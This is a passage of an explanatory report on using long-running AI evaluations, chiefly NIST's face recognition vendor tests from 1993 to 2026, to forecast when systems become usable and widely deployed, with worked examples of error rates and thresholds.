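# Forecasting deployment from long-running AI evaluations: face recognition, speech, software and hacking tests

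## What these evaluations measure and what counts as a threshold crossing

Since 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has tested face recognition software that developers send to it. Speech recognition has a similar history, and more recently researchers and government institutes have begun testing AI models on software engineering and hacking. These tests produce scores on a roughly fixed scale, sometimes over decades. If the best system's error rate keeps falling, readers might use the trend to forecast when the technology will be good enough for a given job, and perhaps how soon afterwards people will use it widely. Whether such forecasts work depends a good deal on what the scores measure.

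### How a vendor-submission evaluation works

In a vendor-submission evaluation, developers submit their systems to an independent body, which tests them on data the developers have not seen. The standard example is NIST's face recognition test, which was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) for most of its history. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a programme page last updated in April 2025, lists the current names as FRTE, for tests of who is in a picture, and FATE, for tests of other properties of the picture, such as its quality.

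A developer signs an agreement and sends NIST a compiled software library, which NIST runs as a "black box", without seeing how it works. NIST first checks that the software gives the same outputs on its machines as on the developer's, then times it, runs the full test and publishes the results. The test photographs are sequestered, meaning that NIST withholds them so that nobody can train on them. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out the other precautions. NIST supplies no training images. The software may not adapt to the photographs it processes, and if it tries to contact a server, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests. Each developer may submit only once every four months, partly to save computing time and partly to slow down tuning, because developers learn a little about the hidden data from every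 published score and would learn a lot if they could submit daily.

The publication rules matter as much as the secrecy because they prevent a company from seeing its score before deciding whether to take part. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) rules out anonymous entry and commits NIST to publishing all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without trace only before NIST receives the software. Entry is free and open worldwide, and companies have a commercial reason to accept these terms. Buyers often expect a NIST evaluation, and some contracts require one, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*.

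The software tested in these evaluations may be a prototype that never goes on sale. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) note in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that some companies claiming to do face recognition did not take part, nor did most university groups, so the state of the art is at least as good as the best published score but may be better. Their test also did not cover border gates with live travellers or the accuracy of the people who check the software's suggestions. *Face Recognition*, a slide presentation by the NIST scientist who has long run the tests (Grother, 2026), describes the benchmarks as neither certification nor procurement, so a buyer still has to find out whether a product works in its own building.

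### Public leaderboards and company tests

On a typical public leaderboard, the organisers release the test material, and developers run their own systems and report the results. Developers can therefore train a system on the test material, deliberately or by accident. A NIST challenge that began in 2015 used an intermediate arrangement, in which researchers ran their algorithms on images from NIST and sent back the outputs for scoring, according to *About Face*, Raji and Fried's (2021) survey of more than 100 face datasets.

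Apart from leakage, many academic face benchmarks are limited because they use only searches for people who are in the gallery, the set of enrolled photographs that a search runs against. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) calls this closed retrieval and contrasts it with open search, where the system must also be able to conclude that a face is not there. Grother and colleagues single out MegaFace, a well-known benchmark, for testing only closed retrieval. A developer who knows that a match always exists can return the nearest face every time without penalty, so these benchmarks don't measure false alarms. The usual headline figure, the share of searches that put the right person first, also counts a weak match the same as a strong one.

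When a company tests its own model, it chooses the tasks, the settings and which results to release, so it can leave out poor ones. Company scores are still useful for forecasting because the company can test a system before anyone outside has access to it. But an upward trend in results the company selected is weaker evidence than the same trend from a body that publishes everything it receives.

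An independent test can still be unrealistic. Raji and Fried compare NIST's 2018 announcement of a 0.2 percent failure rate with a series of failed field trials, including one in New York in which the system identified nobody correctly. These results are compatible because the NIST figure came from good-quality portraits, and faces that a camera catches in passing are harder to recognize.

### The error rates

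Verification (1:1) checks whether two photographs show the same person. NIST gives unlocking a phone and checking a passport as examples. Identification (1:N) compares one photograph with a gallery of photographs of many people. In both tasks, the software gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a match when the score reaches a chosen level, called the score cut-off.

Verification can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

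- **False match rate (FMR):** the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts.
- **False non-match rate (FNMR):** the share of same-person pairs that it rejects.

Older reports use the terms "false accept rate" and "false reject rate". Suppose a system gives ten same-person pairs scores of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47 and 0.35. It gives ten different-person pairs scores of 0.62, 0.51, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.19, 0.12 and 0.08. These scores are invented, but the overlap between the two lists is typical. The table shows the results at three cut-offs.

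| Score cut-off | Same-person pairs rejected | FNMR | Different-person pairs accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 10% | 0.62, 0.51, 0.44 | 30% |
| 0.55 | 0.47, 0.35 | 20% | 0.62 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 0.66, 0.58, 0.47, 0.35 | 40% | none | 0% |

The software is the same in every row. Raising the cut-off keeps out more strangers but also turns away more of the right people. The cut-off and the two error rates it produces are together called the operating point. This is why Grother told GCN (2018), a magazine about government technology, that accuracy cannot be stated as a single percentage. Evaluators usually fix one error rate and report the other, for example FNMR at an FMR of one in a million. A better algorithm separates the two lists of scores more clearly, so both error rates fall.

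Identification has a parallel pair of rates:

- **False positive identification rate (FPIR):** the share of searches for people *not* in the gallery that return someone.
- **False negative identification rate (FNIR):** the share of searches for enrolled people that miss them.

A miss can happen because the right person's score fell below the cut-off, or because that person ranked too low to be on the list that reviewers check. FNIR therefore depends on the length of that list as well as on the cut-off.

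Gallery size matters too. If a search amounts to N separate comparisons, each with the same chance of a false match, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, which is roughly N × FMR when the result is small.

At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, about 1 percent of searches for people who are not in a gallery of 10,000 will return a false match. With a gallery of 12 million, the average such search will produce 12. Some products adjust their scores to counter this, so these figures are only a guide. Still, good verification results are weak evidence of how well a system will perform in large searches at the same cut-off.

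To turn an error rate into a workload, multiply:

**expected false alerts = searches of people not enrolled × FPIR**

Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and searches each photograph for an existing record under another name. Nearly all applicants are honest, so nearly all the searches should find nothing. At an FPIR of 0.024 the office gets about 240 false alerts a day. A reviewer who clears ten an hour needs 24 hours for that, or three reviewers need a working day each. The office can choose its FPIR by counting its staff. (FPIR counts searches that return anyone at all. If some return several strangers, the reviewers have more faces to compare than the formula suggests.)

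The same multiplication explains how police can report that most of a system's alerts were wrong while the vendor truthfully reports an error rate of one in a thousand. If a street camera scans 50,000 passers-by at an FPIR of 0.001, the system will raise about 50 false alerts. If ten of the passers-by are wanted and the system spots nine of them, roughly 85 percent of its alerts will be wrong.

### One system, many usability thresholds

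A usability threshold is the error rate or success rate at which a system becomes worth using for one job. Grother and colleagues distinguish three broad uses of identification, which differ too much to share one threshold.

In an *investigation*, a detective has a photograph of an unknown suspect and asks for, say, the 50 most similar faces in a police database. There is no score cut-off, so every search returns candidates, even if the suspect is not in the database. Grother points out that this makes the algorithm's false alarm rate 100 percent by design. The software is useful if the right person usually appears somewhere on the list. Preventing a false accusation depends on the human reviewer, who can also make mistakes.

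Better software saves this detective less labour than one might expect. Let R be the longest list the detective will read, β the share of searches where the suspect really is enrolled, and H(r) the share of those searches that place the right person in the top r. If the detective stops on finding the right face, the average number of faces to examine is

R − β × [H(1) + H(2) + … + H(R − 1)].

With R at 50, half the suspects enrolled and H at 99 percent throughout, the result is about 26. A perfect algorithm would lower it only to 25.5, because most of the work comes from searches for suspects who aren't enrolled.

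The licence office does *negative identification*, which means it assumes that each applicant is not already enrolled under another name. It receives tens of thousands of photographs a day and has few people to check alerts, so it needs a strict cut-off and misses some frauds as a result. The people it most wants to catch may also try to evade the search. A photograph too blurred to yield usable data is an ordinary failure when it comes from a cooperative traveller, but it may be deliberate when it comes from a licence applicant. Grother and colleagues say that the office should investigate such a photograph as if the system had raised an alarm.

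*Positive identification* covers cases where most people who turn up are enrolled, such as passengers returning to a cruise ship. At an unattended gate, a false positive lets a stranger aboard unnoticed, while a false negative delays a passenger, who can go to a staffed desk. The owner will therefore tolerate a fair number of false negatives to keep false positives very rare, as long as the queue at the desk stays short.

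These differences are large. In the 2018 test, one Microsoft algorithm searching 12 million people failed to rank the right person first in 0.45 percent of searches. When NIST set a cut-off that held FPIR to one in a thousand, the algorithm missed the right person in 15.8 percent of searches. The same software could therefore be ready for the detective to use but fall well short of what a high-volume automatic check requires.

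The same cut-off will also generally give different error rates with a different camera or population. Grother shows that an algorithm set to a nominal FMR of about one in 33,000 had an FMR of about one in 1,600 when comparing pairs of young men born in Vietnam. A gate owner who relied on the nominal figure could underestimate the FMR for some of the people using the gate by a factor of twenty.

### Crossings, waves and lead time

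The word "threshold" has three meanings in this field. NIST uses it for the score cut-off, a setting that the system's owner can change quickly. A usability threshold is the level of performance a particular job requires, whether or not anyone has written it down. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a company's safety policy or a government has named in advance as calling for action. For instance, a developer might commit to stronger safeguards once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Usability and capability thresholds can differ, since an attacker may find a model worth using well before it reaches the level in the policy.

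A threshold crossing is the moment when the best measured system passes a usability threshold. For AI agents, the measure may be a success rate or a time horizon (the length of task an agent can be expected to finish). A deployment wave is a rapid spread of real use, by customers, agencies or attackers, after a system becomes usable. Lead time is the period between a crossing becoming visible in published scores and the deployment wave or policy response. The crossing itself can come earlier. Developers submitted the algorithms for NIST's 2018 report in February and June of that year, but the report came out in November, so the ability existed for at least five months before an outside reader could have seen it there.

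Errors in the test can hide a crossing. When Grother and colleagues inspected the failures of the best 2018 algorithms, they found mislabelled people and pictures of tattoos, which no software could have matched correctly. These errors kept the measured miss rate from falling below about 0.18 percent. Nearly half of the false positives they examined at a strict cut-off were the same person under two identities. The published scores cannot show when a system became good enough for a job that requires a miss rate below about 0.18 percent.

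Hindsight is a more serious problem. Anyone who knows the year in which airports began to install face recognition gates can look up the best error rate from the year before and call it the usability threshold, but this doesn't show that the threshold could have predicted the installations. A fair test needs a threshold that somebody set for other reasons: an accuracy requirement in a tender, a staffing limit like the passport office's, or the error rate of the people who do the job now. The scores should come from images and an operating point close to those used in the job. The crossing should precede the wave of deployment by long enough for someone to act, and the delay should be similar enough across uses that a reader could have guessed the next delay from earlier ones.

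Cases where adoption does not follow accuracy are just as important. If a technology spreads as fast in jobs it does badly as in jobs it does well, accuracy was not what held adoption back, and the scores were of little use for predicting its timing. A police force may buy a system that makes many mistakes, and a company may decide against a good one because of its price, the law or its customers' dislike of it. Political reactions need separate evidence. A series of scores could forecast a technology's sales quite well but not when a city would ban it, since legislators may be responding to a wrongful arrest rather than to any published score.

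## Face recognition test results from 1993 to 2026

US government tests have measured face recognition for more than thirty years, though not on one continuous scale. One series tested verification from 1993 to 2006, and another has tested searches through police mugshots since 2010. Errors fell steeply in both. Better photographs produced much of the fall in verification errors between 2002 and 2006. The fall in search errors between 2013 and 2018 came from software alone, so it is much better evidence of how fast algorithms improved.

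### Verification from 1993 to 2006

The tests grew out of FERET, a government research programme that began in September 1993. According to NIST, its goal was to develop automatic face recognition that could assist security, intelligence and law enforcement staff. The programme paid for research, built a large database of photographs and ran evaluations to measure progress. FERET held its last evaluation in September 1997, and the Face Recognition Vendor Tests followed in 2000, 2002 and 2006.

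*FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2007) combines four results from these evaluations into one trend. Each result is the false reject rate (now called FNMR) at a false accept rate (now called FMR) of 0.001.

| Year | False reject rate | System | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 0.79 | Eigenface method, with eye positions supplied | FERET |
| 1997 | 0.54 | University of Southern California, fully automatic | The same FERET set |
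| 2002 | 0.20 | Cognitec, Eyematic and Identix | Low resolution, about 75 pixels between the eyes |
| 2006 | 0.01 | Neven Vision (stills) and Viisage (3D scans) | Very high resolution, about 400 pixels between the eyes, and 3D scans |

Researchers reconstructed the 1993 figure later by programming the eigenface method, an early technique that describes each face as a mixture of standard face patterns, and running it on FERET photographs. Between 1993 and 1997 the error rate on the same photographs fell by about a third. That probably understates the progress, since the older method needed someone to mark the eyes and the newer system found them automatically. The 1997 and 2002 tests did not share a set of photographs, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 0.54 to 0.20 came from better software.

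The causes of the improvement from 2002 to 2006 are easier to separate, because Phillips and colleagues also ran the 2006 software on the low-resolution photographs from 2002. Toshiba's algorithm did best on them, with a false reject rate of about 0.025, and four others came in near 0.05. Phillips and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had cut errors by a factor of four to six, depending on the algorithm. Toshiba's result alone would imply a factor of eight, but its software did not do consistently well on other photographs. Errors fell by a factor of 20 overall, so sharper pictures, more even lighting and software written to exploit them account for the remaining factor of roughly three to five.

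Errors fell twentyfold in four years, halving about every 11 months. With the photographs held fixed, they halved only every 19 to 24 months. An agency that could buy new cameras and rephotograph everyone could hope for the faster rate, but one with an archive of small, compressed pictures could expect only the slower rate.

The 2006 test was also one of the few in this history with a target set beforehand. The Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a government development effort that preceded the test, aimed for a false reject rate of 0.02 at the same false accept rate. Four algorithms met the target on the sharpest still photographs, but none did on the 2002 photographs. However, the target was a research goal, not a requirement of any particular job.

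Human performance also has limits as a threshold for deployment. Phillips and colleagues showed 26 undergraduates 80 pairs of face photos, taken in different lighting, for two seconds each. At a false accept rate of 0.05, six of the seven algorithms tested did as well as the students or better. That rate means accepting one impostor in twenty, which is far too lax for most security uses, and a passport officer can look for longer than two seconds. The researchers had also chosen pairs that about half of the algorithms got right, so the comparison leaves out both the easy pairs and the hardest ones.

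The evidence of progress is firmer for photographs taken in uncontrolled lighting. In January 2005, the best false reject rate any developer reported on these was 0.24, on open data where the developers knew who was in each picture. The best systems in 2006 had rates of roughly 0.10 to 0.15 on sequestered data, where developers did not have the answers and one would normally expect worse scores.

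### Mugshot searches from 2010 to 2018

NIST ran large searches of police photographs in 2010, 2013 and 2018, and published the 2013 results in spring 2014. The main measure is the rank-1 miss rate, the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to put the right person at the top of the list.

Progress was slow at first. Grother and colleagues report that the Japanese company NEC, whose software led the field, reduced its misses by about 30 percent between 2010 and 2013, while other active developers reduced theirs by about 10 percent. In 2018 the team rebuilt the 2013 test exactly, with the same gallery of 1.6 million people, and ran new software on it.

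| How NIST scored the search | Best miss rate, October 2013 | Best miss rate, June 2018 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold |
| Right person ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold |
| Right person above a cut-off giving FPIR 0.001 | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold |

The first two rows are the source of NIST's often-repeated finding that face recognition became 20 times better. The photographs were the same in both years, so better cameras explain none of the improvement. The bottom row, which is less well known, shows that the improvement was only about a third as large when the software had to avoid false alarms as well as find the right person.

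Grother and colleagues attribute the change to deep convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes small filters across an image in successive layers, with early layers detecting edges and later ones detecting larger patterns. It learns these filters from labelled photographs. For face recognition, developers train the network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, so that two photographs of the same person give similar templates even if the head has turned or the light has changed. Earlier systems relied much more on features that engineers had designed, and they performed poorly under such changes.

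*NIST Symposium*, a 2024 set of slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, uses two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart as an example. For a 2014 algorithm from the company Cogent, a cut-off low enough to accept the pair would also accept 48 percent of pairs of strangers. For NEC's software from the same year, the figure was 0.2 percent, which was still too high to count as a match. Two algorithms from 2021 and 2022 matched the pair at cut-offs that would accept fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers.

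NIST tests software without seeing inside it, so the explanation rests partly on what developers told the agency, as NIST (2019) acknowledges in an update of the search results. But the pattern of gains supports the explanation, because the new systems improved most visibly on bad lighting and turned heads, which researchers had been training convolutional networks to handle.

At least 28 developers had passed the 2013 leader by June 2018. A change of method helps to explain how so many did so at once. Network designs such as ResNet and Inception had appeared in the academic literature, and a company could start from them without having spent a decade refining the old techniques. NEC's long lead therefore counted for less. In the June 2018 test its software missed the right person at rank 1 in 3.2 percent of searches against 12 million people, compared with 0.45 percent for Microsoft's. Four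 months later a new NEC algorithm missed only 0.31 percent. (NIST notes that the June version prepared templates much faster, so NEC may have given up accuracy for speed.)

Although the methods were public, error rates in a given test still ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50 percent across products. Grother and colleagues advised against deploying the worst systems. A buyer could therefore infer little about a particular product from the twentyfold improvement in face recognition overall.

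### Whether anyone could have seen the break coming

If NEC's rate of improvement from 2010 to 2013 had continued until June 2018, the best rank-1 miss rate would have fallen from 4.1 percent to about 2.4 percent. The actual rate was a tenth of that. A forecast based on the older verification trend would have predicted too much improvement. If misses had kept halving every 19 to 24 months, they would have fallen by 65 to 74 percent between 2010 and 2013, but they fell by only 10 to 30 percent. This second comparison is rough because verification and search are different tasks, but in both cases the earlier rate of improvement did not continue into the next period.

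The scores in the 2014 report showed no sign of the change because they came from software that developers had submitted in October 2013. The change was visible in research outside NIST. In 2014, Facebook researchers published DeepFace, a neural network that they presented as closing the gap to human performance in verification. Other groups followed, and over the next few years training sets grew from around ten thousand people to around ten million.

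It was still hard to tell what this meant for police searches. The new networks were usually tested on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs, and researchers reported accuracy at the setting where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. Grother and colleagues call this an easy task because it tolerates a very high false match rate. If both rates were 3 percent, a search of 1.6 million people would return about 48,000 strangers. The next benchmark, MegaFace, was larger but still did not measure false alarms. A careful reader in 2015 could reasonably have expected the new methods to reach commercial products and to help most with difficult photographs, but had no good way to predict an 18-fold gain by 2018.

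NIST might have caught the change earlier if it had repeated the mugshot search between 2014 and 2018. During those years it published reports on faces in video and on a prize competition for IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and in 2017 it began continuous testing of verification software. These gave readers some newer evidence, but on a smaller scale than the mugshot series.

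The gap makes it almost impossible to date when software crossed a threshold within it. If a police force needed a rank-1 miss rate of 1 percent, and errors fell at a steady rate from October 2013 to June 2018, the best software reached that level in early 2016. But developers improve unevenly, and some cut their misses fivefold between February and June 2018 alone. The software could have reached 1 percent a year or more earlier or later, which is too much uncertainty for measuring a lead time of one or two years.

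Agencies that had bought leading software in 2014 were also worse off, because they had no new public scores on these searches to show how far that software had fallen behind. In 2018 Grother and colleagues urged users to find out whether their installed software predated the new prototypes. NIST later added that police could go back to unsolved cases, because searches that had once found nobody might now succeed.

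### Two miss rates for the same software

NIST's 2018 tests also included a new gallery of 12 million people, where the gap between the measures was far wider. The best rank-1 miss rate was 0.19 percent when the gallery held every available photograph of each person. The fair comparison uses the gallery with one recent photograph of each person. On that gallery, as noted earlier, Microsoft missed 0.45 percent at rank 1 and 15.8 percent at an FPIR of 0.001. At the same FPIR, Yitu, a Chinese company, missed 12.4 percent, and the best entry, from SIAT, a research institute in Shenzhen, missed 10.7 percent.

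The two measures give different results because the right person's photograph can come first with a weak score, as long as it scores higher than the other photographs in that search. To clear the cut-off, it must score above a fixed level, which is set using searches for people who are not in the gallery. Each of those searches produces a best lookalike out of 12 million faces, and holding FPIR to 0.001 means setting the cut-off above the best lookalike's score in 999 of every 1,000 searches. Dividing 0.001 by 12 million gives the approximate false match rate for a single comparison, about one in 12 billion. A blurred or 15-year-old photograph of the right person often scores below that cut-off.

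Gallery size has little effect on the rank-1 miss rate. When Grother and colleagues increased the gallery from 640,000 people to 12 million, Microsoft's rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.45 percent. They fit the increase with a power law, *a* × N^*b*, where *b* is 0.17 for this algorithm. Multiplying the gallery by about 19 multiplies the miss rate by 19^0.17, or about 1.6. An investigator can search a national database almost as successfully as a regional one if someone reviews the results.

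At strict cut-offs, twins cause errors that better photographs won't fix. Grother and colleagues enrolled one twin and searched for the other. All five algorithms tested returned the wrong identical twin in at least 99 percent of searches. They also often confused fraternal twins, except for many pairs of different sex. NIST later estimated that the 12 million people include hundreds of thousands of twins. People enrolled under two identities also produce high scores. A cut-off high enough to exclude all these scores also excludes many genuine matches.

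By 2018, face recognition was fairly clearly good enough for investigations, at least with good mugshots. The best software nearly always put the right person at the top of the list of candidates, and a detective reads the list anyway. The 2013 software, which had the right person in the top 20 in 97 percent of searches, may already have been good enough for some detectives.

At an unattended gate that identified people from a gallery of 12 million, even the best system would have sent about 107 of every 1,000 enrolled travellers to the staffed desk. Grother and colleagues similarly wrote that a person would need to adjudicate at least 10 percent of images, because the scores for true matches could not be told apart from those for false ones.

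The licence office from the earlier example is harder to classify. With 10,000 honest applicants a day, an FPIR of 0.001 produces ten false alerts, about an hour's work for one reviewer. The office would miss between one in nine and one in six frauds. That is a poor result if the aim is to guarantee one licence per person, but catching more than four-fifths of frauds might be a worthwhile improvement for an office with no automatic search.

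Results were much better for smaller galleries with more recent photographs. On the rebuilt 2013 test, Yitu's algorithm missed 1.6 percent at the same FPIR, against 12.4 percent in the new test. The older gallery was less than a seventh of the size, and its photographs ran from 2000 to 2009. The new set continued to 2017, which left more time for faces to change. Automatic search may already have been usable on a well-kept database of a million or two people, but someone who read only the results for 12 million might have concluded that it did not yet work at any size.

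### When the strict miss rate fell

Archived NIST reports show how the strict-cut-off result changed after June 2018. These are NIST's 2019 update, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020), and a later draft with the same title (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021). All the figures below are for 12 million people at an FPIR of 0.001.

| NIST edition | Photographs per person | Best miss rate | Other leading systems |
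|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | One, recent | 10.7% (SIAT) | 12.4% (Yitu), 15.8% (Microsoft) |
| September 2019 | One, recent | 5.8% (NEC) | 11.1% (Yitu), 15.6% (Microsoft) |
| February 2020 | All available | 4–7% (SenseTime and NEC) | Over 10% |
| March 2021 | One, recent | 3–5% (SenseTime and NEC) | Over 8% |

The best miss rate nearly halved between June and October 2018 because NEC's fell from 20.0 to 5.8 percent, while Microsoft's and Yitu's hardly changed. If the owner of a gate had required a miss rate below 10 percent, the first software to qualify reached NIST at the end of October 2018. NIST had planned to publish the results in the first quarter of 2019, but the formal report is dated September, almost a year after the software arrived. A buyer who wanted a choice of several suppliers had to wait longer, since in March 2021 only two of the leading systems had miss rates below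 8 percent.

Much of NEC's advantage seems to come from its tolerance of ageing. NIST enrolled the earliest photograph of 3.1 million adults and searched with pictures taken up to 18 years later. At an FPIR of 0.001, Microsoft's June software missed 2.7 percent when the photographs were no more than two years apart, and 25.9 percent when they were 14 to 18 years apart. An October algorithm from NEC missed 0.7 and 2.7 percent. An organisation that replaced its photographs every few years could have got comparable results with less advanced software. The usability threshold for automatic search therefore depends on how often an organisation takes new pictures, which no published score can determine.

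Small differences between editions need some caution. NEC's October 2018 algorithm missed 7.9 percent of searches in the September 2019 edition, on the gallery with all available photographs. In February 2020 the same software missed at most 7 percent on what appears to be the same gallery. In March 2020 Grother and colleagues removed the tattoos mentioned earlier and other unsuitable pictures, such as profile views and photographs hanging on walls behind the subject, which lowered the miss rates of all algorithms.

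The clean-up greatly affects rank-1 miss rates but has little effect on miss rates at the strict cut-off. NIST had already calculated corrected figures for some 2018 algorithms. Removing the bad pictures lowered NEC's rank-1 miss rate from 0.31 to 0.13 percent and Microsoft's miss rate at the strict cut-off from 15.8 to 15.6 percent, a drop of about 0.2 percentage points in both cases. A reader who compared rank-1 scores from before and after March 2020 could therefore mistake the clean-up for a large technical advance, but the fall at the strict cut-off from more than 10 percent to between 3 and 5 percent is mostly real.

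A simple forecast would also have got that fall about right. On the exact repeat, misses at an FPIR of 0.001 dropped from 9.7 to 1.6 percent in 56 months, halving about every 21 months. At the same rate, the 10.7 percent of June 2018 would have fallen to roughly 3.8 percent by early 2021, and the published range was 3 to 5 percent. This is one success with a trend drawn through two points, and most of the improvement came in a single jump, so it would be unwise to rely on it. It does suggest that the trend was more useful after the new method had spread through the industry than just before.

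More frequent testing also helped. NIST planned to update the search results about once a month from early 2020. The updates were less regular than planned, with none between March and December 2020, but a nine-month gap is much less of a problem than one of more than four years.

The mugshot figures are averages over mostly good photographs of cooperative people. They don't show differences between demographic groups, which NIST covered in a separate report in December 2019. Miss rates were many times higher on unposed pictures from the internet.

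### Slower gains from 2021 to 2026

After 2021 the easiest tests began to reach saturation, where the best systems all score so well that the test can no longer separate them. The first signs had appeared in the 2018 results, in which the lowest miss rate NIST recorded was 0.038 percent, or 58 misses in 154,549 searches. NIST staff examined the remaining misses and found bruised and bandaged faces, people who had aged, and a face printed on a T-shirt. Further progress on such a test depends as much on the contents of the database as on the software.

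Grother, Ngan and Watson's slides show results for Rank One Computing, a company in Denver, under the heading "accuracy gains continue". Its verification software rejected 28 percent of genuine pairs in 2017 and under 0.2 percent in 2023, at a false match rate of one in a million. In searches of 1.6 million people with an FPIR of 1 percent, its miss rate fell from 31 percent in 2018 to under 0.3 percent in 2023. Both error rates fell more than a hundredfold, but Rank One began well behind the leaders. The best systems of 2018 already missed very few people in galleries of that size, so the company's progress shows how quickly a weaker developer could catch up rather than how fast the best systems improved.

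*Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) measures progress among the best algorithms more directly. Brendan Klare, who works for the same company, now called ROC, gave the talk at a NIST conference. Using NIST's published tables, he compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones on each test. Verification scores on mugshots had barely changed. Errors had fallen by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 on visa and border photographs, and by a factor of more than three on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera. A vendor has an interest in how buyers read these scores, but a finding of little progress on mugshots is unlikely to help sales, and anyone could check it against the tables.

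Klare thought that if the ten best algorithms all gave the same "wrong" answer about a pair of photographs, a person might have labelled the pair incorrectly. He also argued that the verification test had become too easy. At a false match rate of one in a million, the leading algorithms had similar scores, but in searches with a strict cut-off they still differed noticeably and were improving. He suggested testing verification at one in ten million or one in a hundred million, which would require far more photographs.

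His search comparison uses an FPIR of 0.003, three times as lenient as the setting in the table above. In the 2021 edition, Grother and colleagues found that the miss rates of the two best algorithms stayed fairly flat as the cut-off tightened, until false positives fell to about one search in 400 (0.0025), and then rose rapidly. A setting of 0.003 is just short of that point, so an organisation that could accept only one false alarm per thousand searches might have a considerably higher miss rate than the score implies.

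Trade coverage of the later updates usually gives one headline percentage. In February 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, the French company Idemia matched 99.88 percent of searches in the 12-million mugshot category, and the latest improvements across the field were incremental. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported that by April 2025 NEC had the lowest error rate in the same category, 0.07 percent. Neither figure can be compared with the 3 to 5 percent of 2021 without the false positive rate that goes with it, but a reader who compared them anyway could easily think that unattended searches had become fifty times more reliable.

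In 2025 NIST interrupted the series again, this time briefly. It suspended its face and iris tests until September 8 to upgrade its computers and bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). New datasets help when old ones have saturated, but they create the same problem as the better cameras of 2006. Unless NIST also runs old software on the new photographs, or new software on the old ones, a change in scores after September 2025 could come from either the software or the photographs.

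Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N* reported that most of the leading search algorithms in the mid-February 2026 update were the same as at the end of 2025. Software that QazSmartVision had submitted at the end of 2024 still had the lowest miss rate in several categories. NIST has continued to publish search results since then, and in August IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top placings in a new round.

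## Identity checks at borders, at airports and on phones

People at a passport gate or unlocking a phone usually want to be recognized, so they look at the camera, and the photograph on file tends to be good. By 2018 the best face recognition software was probably accurate enough for most of these uses. But governments and companies adopted it at very different times, and the timing depended more on laws, budgets and equipment than on test scores.

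### Scores on visa and border photographs

NIST's continuous verification test began in early 2017 with few entrants. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* plotted results for four algorithms that March (Grother and Ngan, 2017), and later editions listed 32 in August (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2017) and 62 the following February (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018). The algorithms compared pairs of visa photographs of people from more than 100 countries, including children. Roughly ten billion of the pairs showed two different people, which allowed NIST to measure very low false match rates.

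| Edition | Best FNMR at FMR of 1 in 10,000 | Best FNMR at FMR of 1 in a million | Median FNMR at FMR of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 24% |
| February 2018 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 19% |

These pictures were about as small as those in the low-resolution set from 2002. The best 2006 software also rejected about 2.5 percent of genuine pairs in that set, but at a false match rate of one in a thousand. The comparison is rough because the photographs differ, but it suggests that by 2018 software rejected the same share of genuine pairs while making about a thousandth as many false matches.

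If a border agency had bought a face recognition product of median accuracy in early 2018 and set it to a false match rate of one in a million, it would have turned away almost one in five honest travellers.

NIST's usual method also pairs strangers at random, which makes them easy to tell apart. Someone who borrows a passport will pick one from a person of the same sex and similar age. Grother and colleagues therefore also set the cut-off using strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the best algorithm, made by the Chinese company Megvii, then rejected 1.6 percent of genuine pairs, up from 0.5 percent with random strangers. On unposed photographs, with the cut-off set on random strangers at the same false match rate, it rejected 75 percent.

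Border cameras don't take pictures like visa photographs, and in July 2019 NIST added a test closer to border conditions. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) describes it as comparing good application portraits with webcam photographs from border crossings. In the webcam photographs, many travellers were not quite facing the camera and had bright light behind them. The United States was already running face checks at departure gates when NIST added the test.

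Good scores later became common. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reported that, as of April 2023, 233 of 503 algorithms exceeded 99 percent accuracy in comparing a posed picture with a visa photograph. None did so in comparing an unposed picture with one from a kiosk. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 that the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs had a false non-match rate of 1.08 percent at a false match rate of one in a million. More than a hundred algorithms therefore did better on border photographs than the best one had on visa photographs in 2018.

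### The aircraft-boarding simulation

At a US departure gate, the airline's camera photographs each passenger, and software searches for a match in a small gallery of photos of people booked on that flight. A match replaces the boarding pass and, for foreign visitors, notifies US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) that they have left.

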